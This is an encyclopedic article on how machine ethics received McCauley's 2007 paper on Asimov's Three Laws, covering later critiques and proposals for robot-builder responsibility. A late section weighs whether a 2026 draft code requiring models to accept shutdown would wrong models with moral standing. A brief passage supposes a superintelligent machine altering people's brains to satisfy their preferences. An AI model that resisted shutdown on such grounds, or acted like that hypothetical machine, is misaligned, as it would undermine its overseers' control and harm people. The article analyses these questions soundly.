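# How machine ethics received Lee McCauley's "AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics"

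## What McCauley argued in 2007

"AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics" is a 2007 article by Lee McCauley, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. McCauley treated the public's fear of intelligent robots as a misconception, asked whether engineers could build Isaac Asimov's fictional safety rules into real machines, and called on the people who make robots to take personal responsibility for them. The question about Asimov's rules belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. The article ends with a pledge for roboticists, which belongs to robot ethics, the study of the moral duties of people who design, deploy and use robots.

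### The Three Laws and the Frankenstein complex

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov first stated all three Laws of Robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. A robot ordered to walk into an empty furnace must therefore obey, because the Second Law outranks the Third, but it must refuse an order to push someone in, because that would break the First.

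In the later stories the Laws are part of the mathematics of a robot's artificial brain, rather than sentences it looks up, and Asimov's fictional engineers cannot design a working brain without them. Asimov also took the Laws fairly seriously outside the fiction. He thought they only spelled out what toolmakers already do when they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers. When people asked whether the Laws would ever govern real robots, he said yes, but added ruefully that human beings are not always rational.

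Asimov wrote his robot stories in reaction to a plot he was tired of. Roger Clarke, whose two-part article on the Laws (1993 and 1994) McCauley cites, quotes Asimov's memory of the formula from the 1920s: "robots were created and destroyed their creator". The models were Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and the play *R.U.R.*, short for "Rossum's Universal Robots". Asimov called the unreasoning fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex. The two brothers who wrote as Eando Binder resisted the plot too. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) recounts that they began a series about a robot named Adam Link in 1939 with a story called "I, Robot", a title that Asimov's publisher later reused against Asimov's wishes. Asimov met the brothers that May and started his own story about a sympathetic robot three days later.

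McCauley used the term more widely. In the abstract of a 2007 poster he described the complex as the public's fear of human-made technologies when they enter what people commonly take to be God's domain. That is a different fear, though the same person may well have both. Somebody who thinks that making an artificial mind is sacrilege will not feel much better on hearing that the mind is harmless. So an argument that robots will not rebel answers Asimov's version of the complex and leaves a good part of McCauley's untouched. (Shelley's novel fits neither version very well. Her creature turns violent only after its maker has run away from it and other people have rejected it, and the book is largely about a maker's neglect of the thing he made. That is closer to where McCauley ended up than to where Asimov started.)

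### Three papers in one year

McCauley describes the project's origin on his University of Memphis web page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. He had read Asimov in high school and returned to the robot books as an adult. By then robotics was his profession, and he was a researcher at the university's FedEx Institute of Technology. He learned from Asimov's essays that Asimov fully expected engineers to implement the Laws. McCauley began to wonder whether Asimov had a point, and whether anyone in AI or robotics had ever considered implementing them.

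McCauley wrote up the material three times in 2007, so a later citation of "McCauley 2007" could refer to any of the three versions. The least substantial is a poster for a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on socially assistive robotics (robots that help people through social contact). Its abstract is nearly all about fear. McCauley promises historical evidence of the fear, reasons why it is unfounded, and a way for AI researchers to calm it. This version is also the most combative. He complains that several people have made their names partly by "fanning this flame", and he mocks the idea of "a marauding species of homicidal robots".

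"The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Three Laws" is the workshop version, from AAAI's *Human Implications of Human-Robot Interaction*. Other papers at the workshop covered the moral status of service robots in Paul Tillich's theology and how creating ethical robots would affect human beings. In his paper, McCauley calls public fear the biggest hurdle that intelligent robots will face, and asks robotics laboratories, especially those building autonomous humanoids, to take it into account. He reports that the researchers he consulted gave good reasons to think the Laws impractical, and he concludes that roboticists should hold themselves to a standard like the Hippocratic oath.

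The journal article is twelve pages long. Its abstract covers the fear, Asimov's response and the practitioners' opinions. It also includes an argument against robotic rebellion and suggestions for putting safety constraints into intelligent robots, neither of which is in the workshop abstract. It mentions a "call for personal responsibility" but does not name the oath.

McCauley doesn't say in the poster abstract who had been fanning the flame, but the article's reference list has some obvious candidates. He cites "Why the future doesn't need us", the computer scientist Bill Joy's April 2000 essay in *Wired*; two books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005); *Robot* (1998) by the roboticist Hans Moravec; and *I, Cyborg* (2002) by Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor who had electronics implanted in his body.

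Slashdot's *Spiritual Robots Symposium* advertised a free public event at Stanford on April 1, 2000, where Douglas Hofstadter had assembled three of these people, Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy, to discuss whether computers would overtake humanity "intellectually and spiritually" within a few decades. Joy was alarmed by the prospect, while Kurzweil was mostly looking forward to it, although much of his forecast could alarm other people. In the summary given in *Do Computers Dream*, an article about his ideas, machines become conscious, robot factories design better robots "not always with human interests in mind", and by 2099 the law recognizes conscious machines as a species in their own right. Moravec's curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, describes his book more mildly, as considering "the implications of evolving robot intelligence". If these are the flame-fanners, then McCauley was grouping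 enthusiasts with a pessimist. That makes some sense, because they all forecast that machines will surpass people, and the forecast can frighten readers whether or not its author is afraid.

### What the roboticists answered

McCauley's evidence on the Laws comes from a handful of emails with AI and robotics researchers whom he had met or whose papers he knew. He reproduces his message on the University of Memphis page, "more or less" as sent. In it, he observed that the media and Hollywood were feeding a general fear of intelligent robots. He restated the Laws and explained that Asimov imagined them embedded in the robot's brain at such a low level that it could not break them. He then asked how implementable the Laws might be "in future intelligent robots". Almost everyone replied, and he published five of the answers with permission. The exchange must have taken place by early June 2006,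 because one of the five, Aaron Sloman, put up a web page about the Laws shortly afterwards, and McCauley's reference list records a visit to it on June 9.

The most common complaint was about the words in the Laws. James Kuffner, of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, asked what it means to "come to harm" and how he was supposed to encode that in a digital computer. Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, said that most robots could not even recognize a person, and that "human" is an easier concept than the others in the Laws, such as harm, intention, self and other. Sloman, a professor of AI and cognitive science at Birmingham, showed that "harm" is vague even in everyday use. A parent who scolds or forcibly restrains a child about to do something dangerous is being a good parent, but a stranger who did the same might be doing harm.

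Blank pointed out that a robot with all these concepts would still have to predict what would happen if it acted, and judge that outcome against the rule. David Bourne, a principal scientist in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, turned this into something like an impossibility argument. Before a fast move, a robot arm ought to check whether a person is in the way. But the check may miss the danger, and checking is itself an action with consequences, which the robot ought to check too, and so on in what Bourne called a "never ending spiral". By this argument, a robot cannot know that its next action is safe, but Bourne thought it should look anyway.

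Blank also objected to embedding the Laws, the part of Asimov's scheme that McCauley had stressed in his question. He thought the behavior of a robot clever enough to understand the Laws would probably emerge from many interacting lower-level systems rather than from neat rules. If engineers gave it the Laws in words, it would follow them about as well as people follow spoken rules. They would find that nobody knows the robot's internal language if they tried to wire the Laws in at a lower level. Blank compared this to using brain surgery to stop people breaking the law, and asked how many millions of neurons the surgeon would have to adjust. Maja Matarić, who directed a robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, made a related point from practice. She said the software that keeps a robot safe is complex and distributed, and does not break down easily into a hierarchy of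 rules.

Bourne also questioned the ranking of the Laws and thought the Third Law was "not a very good one", because people make so many mistakes when they program machines. A computer objects before it deletes a file, and most robots refuse an order to move faster or push harder than their design allows, "as they should". In these cases self-protection comes before obedience, the reverse of Asimov's order. Bourne compared the Laws to a military chain of command, in which a private goes to his death on an officer's word because the officer supposedly knows more, but noted that even armies make exceptions for a field commander with better local knowledge. Sloman worried about conflict within the First Law, because preventing harm to one person can mean harming another, and what hurts someone now may help them later. Utilitarian philosophers encountered this problem centuries ago, and Asimov's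 wording does not settle it.

Only Sloman asked whether anyone *should* implement the Laws. He found them "pretty silly", a form of racialism or speciesism. If a robot is as intelligent as a person, has lived as long and has as many friends and dependents, he saw no reason to put it under different ethical laws from everybody else. This objection doesn't depend on whether the Laws are practical, and implementing them perfectly would make the discrimination worse.

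McCauley rightly calls the five emailed responses "unscientific" in the workshop abstract. He chose people he knew or had read, does not say exactly how many he asked, and included his own view of public fear with his question. The responses therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of roboticists rejected the Laws in 2006. The best evidence about the field as a whole is a remark by Matarić, which can be checked against the textbooks, that every roboticist knew the Laws but no robotics textbook included them.

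But an objection can be sound without a representative sample behind it. If Blank is right that engineers cannot write a moral rule into a system whose internal language they do not know, it does not matter whether his colleagues agree. The more serious problem is that McCauley had asked about future robots and got many answers about present ones. Kuffner was talking about "computers today", and Bourne concluded that a faithful application was "a long way off", which is a forecast of delay. The objections that would still apply to a much better robot are Bourne's regress, Blank's doubt about wiring rules into a system nobody can read, and Sloman's conflicts between harms. These show that the Laws cannot serve as a guarantee, but they do not obviously show that a robot could never follow them tolerably well most of the time, as a decent person might.

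### Rebellion, the oath and the safety constraints

In his abstracts, McCauley calls the fear of intelligent machines a "deep-seated misconception of technology" and announces an argument against a robot revolt, but he doesn't give its premises. The closest thing to a full argument in the material he published online is in Sloman's email, but that argument is Sloman's and isn't evidence of what McCauley's article argues.

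Sloman's stock answer to journalists was that intelligent machines are very unlikely to treat human beings more dreadfully than human beings already treat each other. He attributed the way people treat each other to religious intolerance, nationalism, racialism, greed and sadism, and argued that the more intelligent a machine is, the less likely it is to act from such motives, since it will have "far better goals to pursue". He added that whatever methods we find for raising people who are not monsters should also work on machines with humanlike minds. He thought the designers of other machines had the same responsibilities as the designers of nuclear power plants or giant dams, and that most threats from robots in the foreseeable future would be tiny by comparison, partly because progress in AI is so hard.

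The comparison offers little reassurance, given what people do to each other. The claim about the pace of AI was a judgment made in 2006, limited by what was known then. The argument depends mostly on the idea that more intelligent machines would have better goals, which Sloman asserts without defending and which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later denied outright. The argument also assumes that machines would have to be cruel or greedy to be dangerous.

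The oath is McCauley's own proposal. In the workshop abstract, he puts the responsibility on "the roboticists of today and the future" and asks them to accept a standard that keeps the spirit of Asimov's Laws. Matarić had used a similar phrase, telling him that the rules were unusable as written but that their spirit was "very much alive and well" wherever robots work with people. As a medical model, McCauley cites the modern version of the Hippocratic oath that Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964. The abstracts describe the purpose of the roboticist's oath but leave its wording to the papers. Similar proposals have recurred since. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a commentary on later ones, gives the usual reasoning that as AI takes on more life-critical work, its developers should accept more responsibility for how they develop it.

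Moving the rule from the robot to its builder removes several objections. A roboticist can recognize a human being and has a working idea of harm, so the rule no longer depends on someone finding the right neurons. Other objections remain. Like Bourne's robot, the builder cannot foresee everything a robot will do, and when protecting one person endangers another, an oath to avoid harm helps no more than the First Law did. Sloman's moral complaint also survives in part, because if the builder swears to produce robots that put humans first, the robots are still under special laws. And an oath works only on people who take it and mean it, which depends more on professions and institutions than on robotics.

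In the journal article, McCauley also suggests ways to implement safety constraints, rather than leaving everything to conscience. He had reported that the Laws were impractical, but a safety constraint can be much simpler than a moral law. Bourne had described two such constraints in his reply. One is for a robot arm to check for obstructions before it swings, which requires a sensor and a stopping rule. The other is a controller that rejects excessive torque, which requires only a numerical limit.

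## The Three Laws as rules for machines, and who cited McCauley against them

Unlike a torque limit, the Three Laws need interpretation at every step, and critics have attacked them on three grounds. The words may be too vague to program. The Laws may conflict, with one another or within a single Law, and leave the robot without an answer. Or they may be unjust to the robot, if it has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Sloman raised all three objections in one email to McCauley. Each calls for a different repair, and a repair for one can make another worse.

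### One order, three objections

Asimov supplied a good test case himself. In "The Bicentennial Man", a story from 1976, human bullies order a robot named Andrew to take himself apart. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, use the scene to show how unsuitable the Laws are: the Second Law obliges Andrew to obey, and the First stops him from fighting the bullies off, since he would hurt them. (Michael Anderson is a computer scientist and Susan Leigh Anderson a philosopher.)

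Before any Law applies, Andrew has to decide whether he has been given an order. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that a robot must be able to tell an order from a casual request, and a jeer of "why don't you take your arms off" could be either. Andrew also has to decide what counts as harm. Asimov's robots may ignore an order to self-destruct if obeying it would harm a human being, and Andrew lives with a family who are fond of him. The wording of the First Law leaves open whether their grief would be a harm. In another Asimov story, a mind-reading robot does count hurt feelings as harm, and so tells people whatever they want to hear. If Andrew counts grief, he can refuse the bullies, but he will then have grounds to refuse many ordinary orders too.

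As Asimov wrote the story, the ranking gives Andrew a clear answer, because obedience outranks self-protection. The conflict objection applies if we add an earlier order from his owner to be home by noon. The Laws don't favor an owner over a stranger, so, as Clarke notes, one person can countermand another. Andrew then has two orders of equal force and no rule for choosing between them. Asimov's later novels call the result "mental freeze-out". A robot gets stuck in a similar way in "Runaround", where a weak order to approach a source of danger and a strong drive to protect itself leave it circling at the distance where the two balance. A strict ranking would have prevented this, since even a weak order would override self-protection, but it would also make a robot walk to its destruction on a weak order.

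If neither difficulty arises, and Andrew knows exactly what the bullies mean, has no conflicting orders, and faces a clear ranking of the Laws, he takes himself apart. He has not malfunctioned, and better sensors or more precise wording would only make him obey sooner. Anyone who thinks this outcome is wrong is objecting to the Laws themselves, or at least to the Second.

### Who pressed which objection

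Clarke argued at the greatest length that the Laws are vague and can conflict. He read Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about a design and collected the ways the design fails. An order to pull a bar "firmly" ruins an experiment because the robot is much stronger than the person giving it. One robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, another serves it, and together they poison someone without either knowingly doing harm. Clarke adds his own example of a burglar who could disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait, if a waiting robot ignores the Laws.

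The repairs in the stories don't fare much better. Officials in one of them want robots to stop "rescuing" staff from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so they obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight toward a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then be free not to bother. When Clarke wrote out the extra rules that the stories seem to assume, his list included a law about robots that build other robots and a "meta-law" forbidding a robot to act at all unless the Laws govern its actions. He warned that the simplicity which had made the Laws attractive was disappearing. There is a recent echo of this in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of rule sets for robots that included versions of the Three Laws amended by Google's Gemini model. The text ran to 650 characters after one amendment, 806 after five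 and 1,101 after ten. (One of the competing rule sets was simply "Do No Harm".)

Clarke concluded that nobody can "reliably constrain the behavior of robots" by devising and applying a set of rules. His evidence is a little odd because it comes from the fiction of Asimov, who admitted that he needed robots to go wrong in order to have a plot. Asimov was relieved that the 61 words of the Laws always held enough ambiguity for one more story. An engineer can learn from such fiction how a rule may fail, but not how often. Clarke's argument is weakest where he moves from Asimov's Laws to rules in general. He thought that many of the Laws' weaknesses were likely to turn up in any robotic code of conduct, and he is probably right, but human legal codes have the same weaknesses and are still quite useful.

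He came close to the injustice objection but didn't press it. He said the Second Law made robots "slaves to humans", and complained that the Laws don't recognize animals or intelligent beings from elsewhere. But his readers were information technologists, and he was mostly asking whether the rules would work.

Sloman did press the point, and he had been thinking about the treatment of robots since at least 1978. On the University of Memphis page, he points McCauley to his book from that year, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, which has an epilogue on cruelty to robots. His 2006 web page is titled "Why Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are Unethical".

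McCauley also cites three 2004 essays from a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". According to Murphy and Woods's *Beyond Asimov* (2009), the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ran the site after the release of the film *I, Robot*. The title of G. Worley's essay, "Robot Oppression: Unethicality of the Three Laws", expresses the injustice objection. The titles of Anders Sandberg's "Too Simple to Be Safe" and M. R. Ames's "3 Laws Don't Quite Cut It" express a different one, that the Laws would not protect people well enough.

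So McCauley had seen at least two writers object that the Laws are unjust. In his abstracts, though, he calls them impractical, not unjust, and asks roboticists to preserve their spirit, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought that spirit was oppressive. Like Clarke, he criticized the Laws because he thought they would not work.

### Susan Anderson's argument from "The Bicentennial Man"

Susan Leigh Anderson (2007) made the most careful version of the injustice objection in the same year that McCauley's article appeared. *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* argues that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the moral status of the machine. This is a stronger claim than Sloman's, since he objected on behalf of robots that resemble people in intelligence, experience and attachments.

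Suppose first that Andrew has moral standing. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being standing, and Anderson considers several candidates, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness and the ability to behave morally. The philosopher Tibor Machan proposed the last of these as the test for having rights, but Anderson thinks it is arguably too strict. A young child has rights, even though the child can't respect other people's rights and so has no duties. If Andrew passes whichever test is correct, then rules that make him obey any bully, even to the point of destroying himself, treat a being with rights as though it had none. A character in the story compares his situation to that of groups of human beings who had to fight for full rights.

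Anderson argues that even if we decide Andrew has no standing, we still have a good reason to treat him with respect. She borrows from Immanuel Kant, who held that our duty to treat animals kindly is owed to humanity rather than to the animals, because a person who is cruel to animals becomes harder toward other people. Anderson applies this reasoning to robots like Andrew without committing herself to Kant's view that animals lack standing.

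Anderson concedes in a note that the Laws are addressed to robots and neither permit nor forbid the bullies to do anything. She answers that, without a further principle about how people should treat robots, it is natural to read the Laws as licensing a permissive attitude. The Laws are therefore a poor foundation, because they wrong Andrew if he has standing, and if he doesn't, they encourage people to behave in a way that is bad for other people.

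The reply about permission seems to be the weakest part. A defender of the Laws could keep them and add a rule forbidding humans to order robots to destroy themselves for fun. That would answer the worry about cruelty if people obeyed the rule, but it would not help Andrew much against people who didn't, because the Second Law would still make him comply. The step that uses Kant also depends on a claim about human psychology that is more plausible for some machines than for others. Tormenting a robot that looks and talks like a person may well coarsen somebody, but it is harder to believe that ordering a warehouse control system to delete itself would.

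Anderson also recommended that the field begin with programs that advise people on ethical questions, because building an adviser doesn't require anyone to judge the moral status of the machine. The Andersons and a colleague had already started on one, MedEthEx, which advised health care workers in a single type of situation.

Her article and McCauley's seem to have been written independently. The journal *AI & Society* received her manuscript in September 2005, about nine months before McCauley's email exchange with the roboticists, and put the article online on March 10, 2007. McCauley cites "The Bicentennial Man" too, but he does not cite Anderson. He could still have added her article, since his reference list includes a news story dated March 16, but six days is not long to notice a new article in another journal. Anderson's reference list includes neither McCauley nor Clarke. She came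 to the Laws through moral philosophy and Asimov's fiction, and had talked to Asimov, whom she credits in a note.

### Learning a principle from judged cases

The Andersons had a method for replacing the Laws. It starts from prima facie duties, which are things one ought to do unless a stronger duty conflicts with them. For instance, a person should keep promises but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Asimov ranked his Laws in the same order for every situation, whereas the order of prima facie duties can vary with how much is at stake under each. The difficulty is in specifying how the order should vary.

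The Andersons had a program work it out from examples. The designers describe cases in which people have already judged which action is right, and rate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. A learning algorithm then uses inductive logic to find a general principle that fits the judgments. This all happens while the software is being designed, so the principle is fixed before the robot is used.

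Anderson and Anderson tried the method on a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot has to balance the good the medicine would do, the harm that might come from missing it, and the patient's right to decide. The resulting principle was that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. They put this principle into Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur, and the most good the dose could do and how long before that benefit is lost. Nao uses these figures to calculate how well each duty is being met as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to leaving the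 patient alone, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

The learned principle deals with conflict directly, because it exists to settle clashes between duties. It does not resolve the vagueness of "harm". Nao needs no definition of the word because the doctor enters how much harm to expect. That is sensible for medication, but it would not have helped Andrew, who had nobody to supply a figure for his family's grief. The Andersons acknowledged that the result was small, a robot choosing among a few options. They also held that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree, which excludes many of the cases Asimov wrote about.

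The method includes no general duty to obey, which gives it an advantage on injustice that the article doesn't dwell on. The Andersons imagine a fuller version, a care robot called EthEl, whose duty to maintain herself competes with her other duties. She makes her rounds under the duty to do good when her batteries are full, and returns to the charger when they run low and nobody needs anything. A bully who told EthEl to dismantle herself would presumably have to show that some duty favored doing so.

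In *Moral machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen provide terms for comparing designs like these. They call the software of existing autonomous systems "ethically blind" because it makes decisions without explicit moral reasoning, and they ask what role ethical theory should play in correcting this. In a top-down design, engineers turn a theory or code into rules for the machine. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its standards from examples or experience. A hybrid design combines the two. The Laws are the standard example of top-down design, and *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, a review of the bioethics of nursing robots, still introduces the approach through Asimov.

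The Andersons' method is probably best described as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches, because the designers choose the duties in advance from moral theory, but the principle for weighing them comes from cases. Wallach and Allen ask an engineering question, for which vagueness and conflict matter more than injustice. Both problems are to be expected with top-down rules, since somebody has to define the terms and set the priorities before the machine meets the situation. Designers of a bottom-up system don't have to do this, but they may then be unable to say which rule the system is following.

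### How often later writers cited McCauley

PhilArchive, an online repository of philosophy papers, listed eight citations for McCauley's article in a copy of its page from November 2025. Its count surely misses many citations from engineering, but other works in the same list, counted in the same way, have far more. Ronald Arkin's 2009 book on governing lethal robots has 70. "Granny and the robots", a 2012 article by Amanda and Noel Sharkey on robot care for elderly people, appeared in the same journal as McCauley's and has 122. Susan Anderson's article had 105 citations on its publisher's page in 2024, but the publisher counts differently, which explains part of the gap between 105 and eight.

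One work that cites McCauley also cites Arkin, the Sharkeys, a defense of military drones, a study of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* and a 2024 paper on artificial consciousness. The citing work must date from 2024 or later, and its mix of sources suggests a broad piece on robots and society in which the Three Laws are one of many topics.

The clearest use of the article as a criticism of the Laws is in Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). The paper surveys proposals for handling the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Section 5.2.1 cites McCauley as one of ten references critical of the Three Laws, out of more than 300 entries in the paper's bibliography. The citation shows that Sotala and Yampolskiy counted him as a critic, but not that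 they took an argument from him or which of the objections they thought he had made.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubts about moral rules go further than McCauley's. They report the view that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine carried it out. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains to make their preferences easier to satisfy. This rule would be the wrong one even if it were clear and consistent and the machine had no rights, because it leaves out most of what people value. The First Law is open to the same complaint, since a robot that may never allow a human being to come to harm has a reason to stop people from climbing mountains. For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it more promising for machines to learn human values, or to have humanlike architectures, than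 to follow a short list of rules.

Other writers took their criticism of the Laws from elsewhere. The Andersons' 2010 article has a timeline of notable moments in machine ethics that includes Clarke's 1993 critique but not McCauley's article. The Andersons did share one of McCauley's main worries, though, that people might reject robots altogether if they suspected them of behaving unethically. *Machine Ethics*, an article from 2023, calls the Laws naive and an unsatisfactory basis for the field, and cites Susan Anderson for the second judgment. It then discusses how hard it is to define harm, much as Kuffner had in his email, and notes that any attempt at machine ethics would face this problem, with or without Asimov's rules.

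### A ranked code for AI models in 2026

Ranked rules have come back into use, this time for AI models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, as THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to judge it by.

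Vagueness is less of an obstacle than it was in 2006. Kuffner had asked how to encode "come to harm", but a language model can usually apply the phrase sensibly as written. The remaining problem is closer to Blank's prediction that a robot clever enough to understand spoken rules would follow them about as well as people do. People often disagree about whether someone has worked around a rule or found a clever way to keep it.

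When the task conflicts with the rules, the draft has the model give up the task. The circling robot in "Runaround" had no such default. The ranking alone doesn't settle what should happen when two people with equal authority disagree about whether to stop the model, which is the same problem as in the quarrel between Andrew's owner and the bullies.

If the models have moral standing, the injustice objection applies almost unchanged, because the draft requires them to accept shutdown, which is roughly what the bullies demanded of Andrew. One difference in Microsoft's favor is that an operator can shut down a model and later restart it from the same stored files, so even a model with interests of its own might lose much less by obeying than Andrew would.

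## Public fear and the duties of robot builders

Microsoft's draft code and Asimov's Laws are both rules for how the machine should behave. McCauley ended up asking engineers to make a promise instead. Two years after his article, Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, took a similar approach in "Beyond Asimov". They kept the format of three laws but rewrote them so that most of the responsibility falls on people.

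### Three laws for the people around the robot

Murphy and Woods start from the distinction between functional and operational morality in Wallach and Allen's book. Functional morality assumes that a robot has enough agency and cognition to make moral decisions itself, as Asimov's robots do. Operational morality links what a robot does, or fails to do, to the decisions of the people who invent, make, deploy and handle it. If a delivery robot runs over somebody's foot, the functional question is whether the robot judged badly, while the operational questions are who chose its sensors and who sent it into a crowd. Murphy and Woods expect these questions about people to matter however autonomous robots become. The law already treats a robot as a product and holds the owner or manufacturer liable.

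Murphy and Woods's replacement for the First Law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon set out to drive autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the necessary permissions, and had to stop in Kansas. The replacement law covers this failure to get permission, which Asimov's First Law doesn't address. Murphy and Woods blame a culture in some research groups of seeking "forgiveness" rather than "permission". They don't think permission is enough, either. They expect a robot to stop or return home when it loses its wireless signal, because every designer knows that this will happen sooner or later, even though nobody can predict when.

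The new Second Law is "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." If someone gives an order beyond their authority, the robot might reply, "please have your superior confirm your request", and it might ignore a hacker. This law would have protected Andrew, the robot whom bullies ordered to take himself apart, because they had no role that entitled them to give that order. But Blank had told McCauley that most robots could not recognize a person, and recognizing a person's role is harder. Murphy and Woods admit that getting robots to do this will take a significant research effort. This part of their scheme relies on the robot's judgment about as much as Asimov's did.

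Murphy and Woods's Third Law gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and still satisfy the other two laws. They describe bomb squad robots, which leave all safety matters to a remote operator. The operator, who is often tired and works through a poor interface with a time delay, may react too late when something goes wrong. Murphy and Woods compare this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Since the 1960s engineers have had a partial remedy called guarded motion, in which a person drives but the software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly overrides it. Murphy and Woods suspect that many robots lack it because the extra sensors cost money. The requirement for smooth handover comes from experience with automation, including autopilots, where an abrupt transfer of control can contribute to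 an accident.

A paper about human responsibility addresses two of its three laws to robots, which is a little odd. Murphy explained the choice in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post for her rescue-robotics center, CRASAR. She drafted the laws one Saturday morning and insisted on three, symmetric with Asimov's, to make a point. Woods thought that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over, and she agreed. The two laws about robots probably work best as specifications for the people who build them.

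### What they shared with McCauley, and what they cited

McCauley would have agreed with Murphy and Woods that the Laws are impractical as written and that the duty lies with people. They differ on how to make people carry it out. McCauley asked for a personal oath, while Murphy and Woods wanted safety plans, checklists, safety officers and "black boxes" that record what a robot was doing when something went wrong. An outsider can more easily check whether a robot has a black box than whether its designer is trying to benefit humanity. An oath for roboticists also doesn't cover the hospital visitor or the tired operator, for whom Murphy and Woods wrote their laws about roles and handover. But McCauley suggested safety constraints as well, and Murphy and Woods appeal to something like conscience when they ask developers to imagine what a group of experts would write about their professionalism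 after an accident.

They also had a different picture of the public. McCauley thought people were too afraid of robots. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), a press release about the new laws, Woods said that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot". In the paper he and Murphy complain that customers tend to be "wildly overconfident" that little will go wrong. Murphy's post for CRASAR has a good example. A researcher told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was simply avoiding sources of heat, and people happen to be warm. Reassuring the public would make this kind of mistake worse. (The same person can of course be afraid of the Terminator and trust a robot vacuum cleaner too much.)

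Murphy and Woods list 17 references, and McCauley's work is not among them. They do cite Sloman's web page on the Laws, next to Susan Anderson's article, as examples of the AI and philosophy communities using the Laws to discuss robots in society. On the University of Memphis page, McCauley says that Sloman put up his site shortly after their email exchange. So there is an indirect link between McCauley and "Beyond Asimov", but it does not show influence. McCauley doesn't say that his question prompted the site, and Murphy and Woods could have found it without ever hearing of him. (They date the page July 27, 2006, nearly seven weeks after the visit that McCauley recorded, so Sloman may have revised it in between.)

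One remark in their paper suggests that they had not read McCauley. They write that, with few exceptions, there had been relatively little discussion of whether robots could perceive and reason well enough to follow the Laws, and the exceptions they cite are Clarke's two articles. McCauley's correspondents had devoted much of their discussion to this question. In her blog post, Murphy says the paper came from her annoyance with two books, Wallach and Allen's and one on living safely with robots, and she doesn't mention McCauley.

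### Measuring the Frankenstein complex

The researchers who turned the Frankenstein complex into a questionnaire took the idea from Frédéric Kaplan's 2004 work on the acceptance of humanoid robots. Kaplan suggested that Western cultures treat the act of creation as taboo, so people there distrust new technologies as such, while people in Japan are more inclined to judge them on their merits. McCauley similarly describes a fear of technologies that enter God's domain.

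For *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues first asked 335 people in Britain and Japan open-ended questions about humanoid robots becoming widespread. The British were less negative overall, but did not want robots to do work requiring empathy, caring or independent decisions. The researchers used statements from the answers to build the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, in which people rate 30 items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The items range from worries about jobs to "The development of humanoid robots is blasphemous."

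In 2013 Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, in *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire*, reported answers from 1,000 Japanese people recruited by a survey company and 146 Westerners recruited through advertisements on social media and a university intranet. They compared the Westerners with a smaller random sample of the Japanese respondents, stratified by age and gender. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, produced five scales.

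| Scale | Western mean | Japanese mean |
|---|---|---|
| General negative attitudes | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| General positive attitudes | 4.97 | 4.29 |
| Principal objections (including blasphemy) | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| Trust in creators | 4.56 | 3.88 |
| Interpersonal fears | 4.01 | 4.01 |

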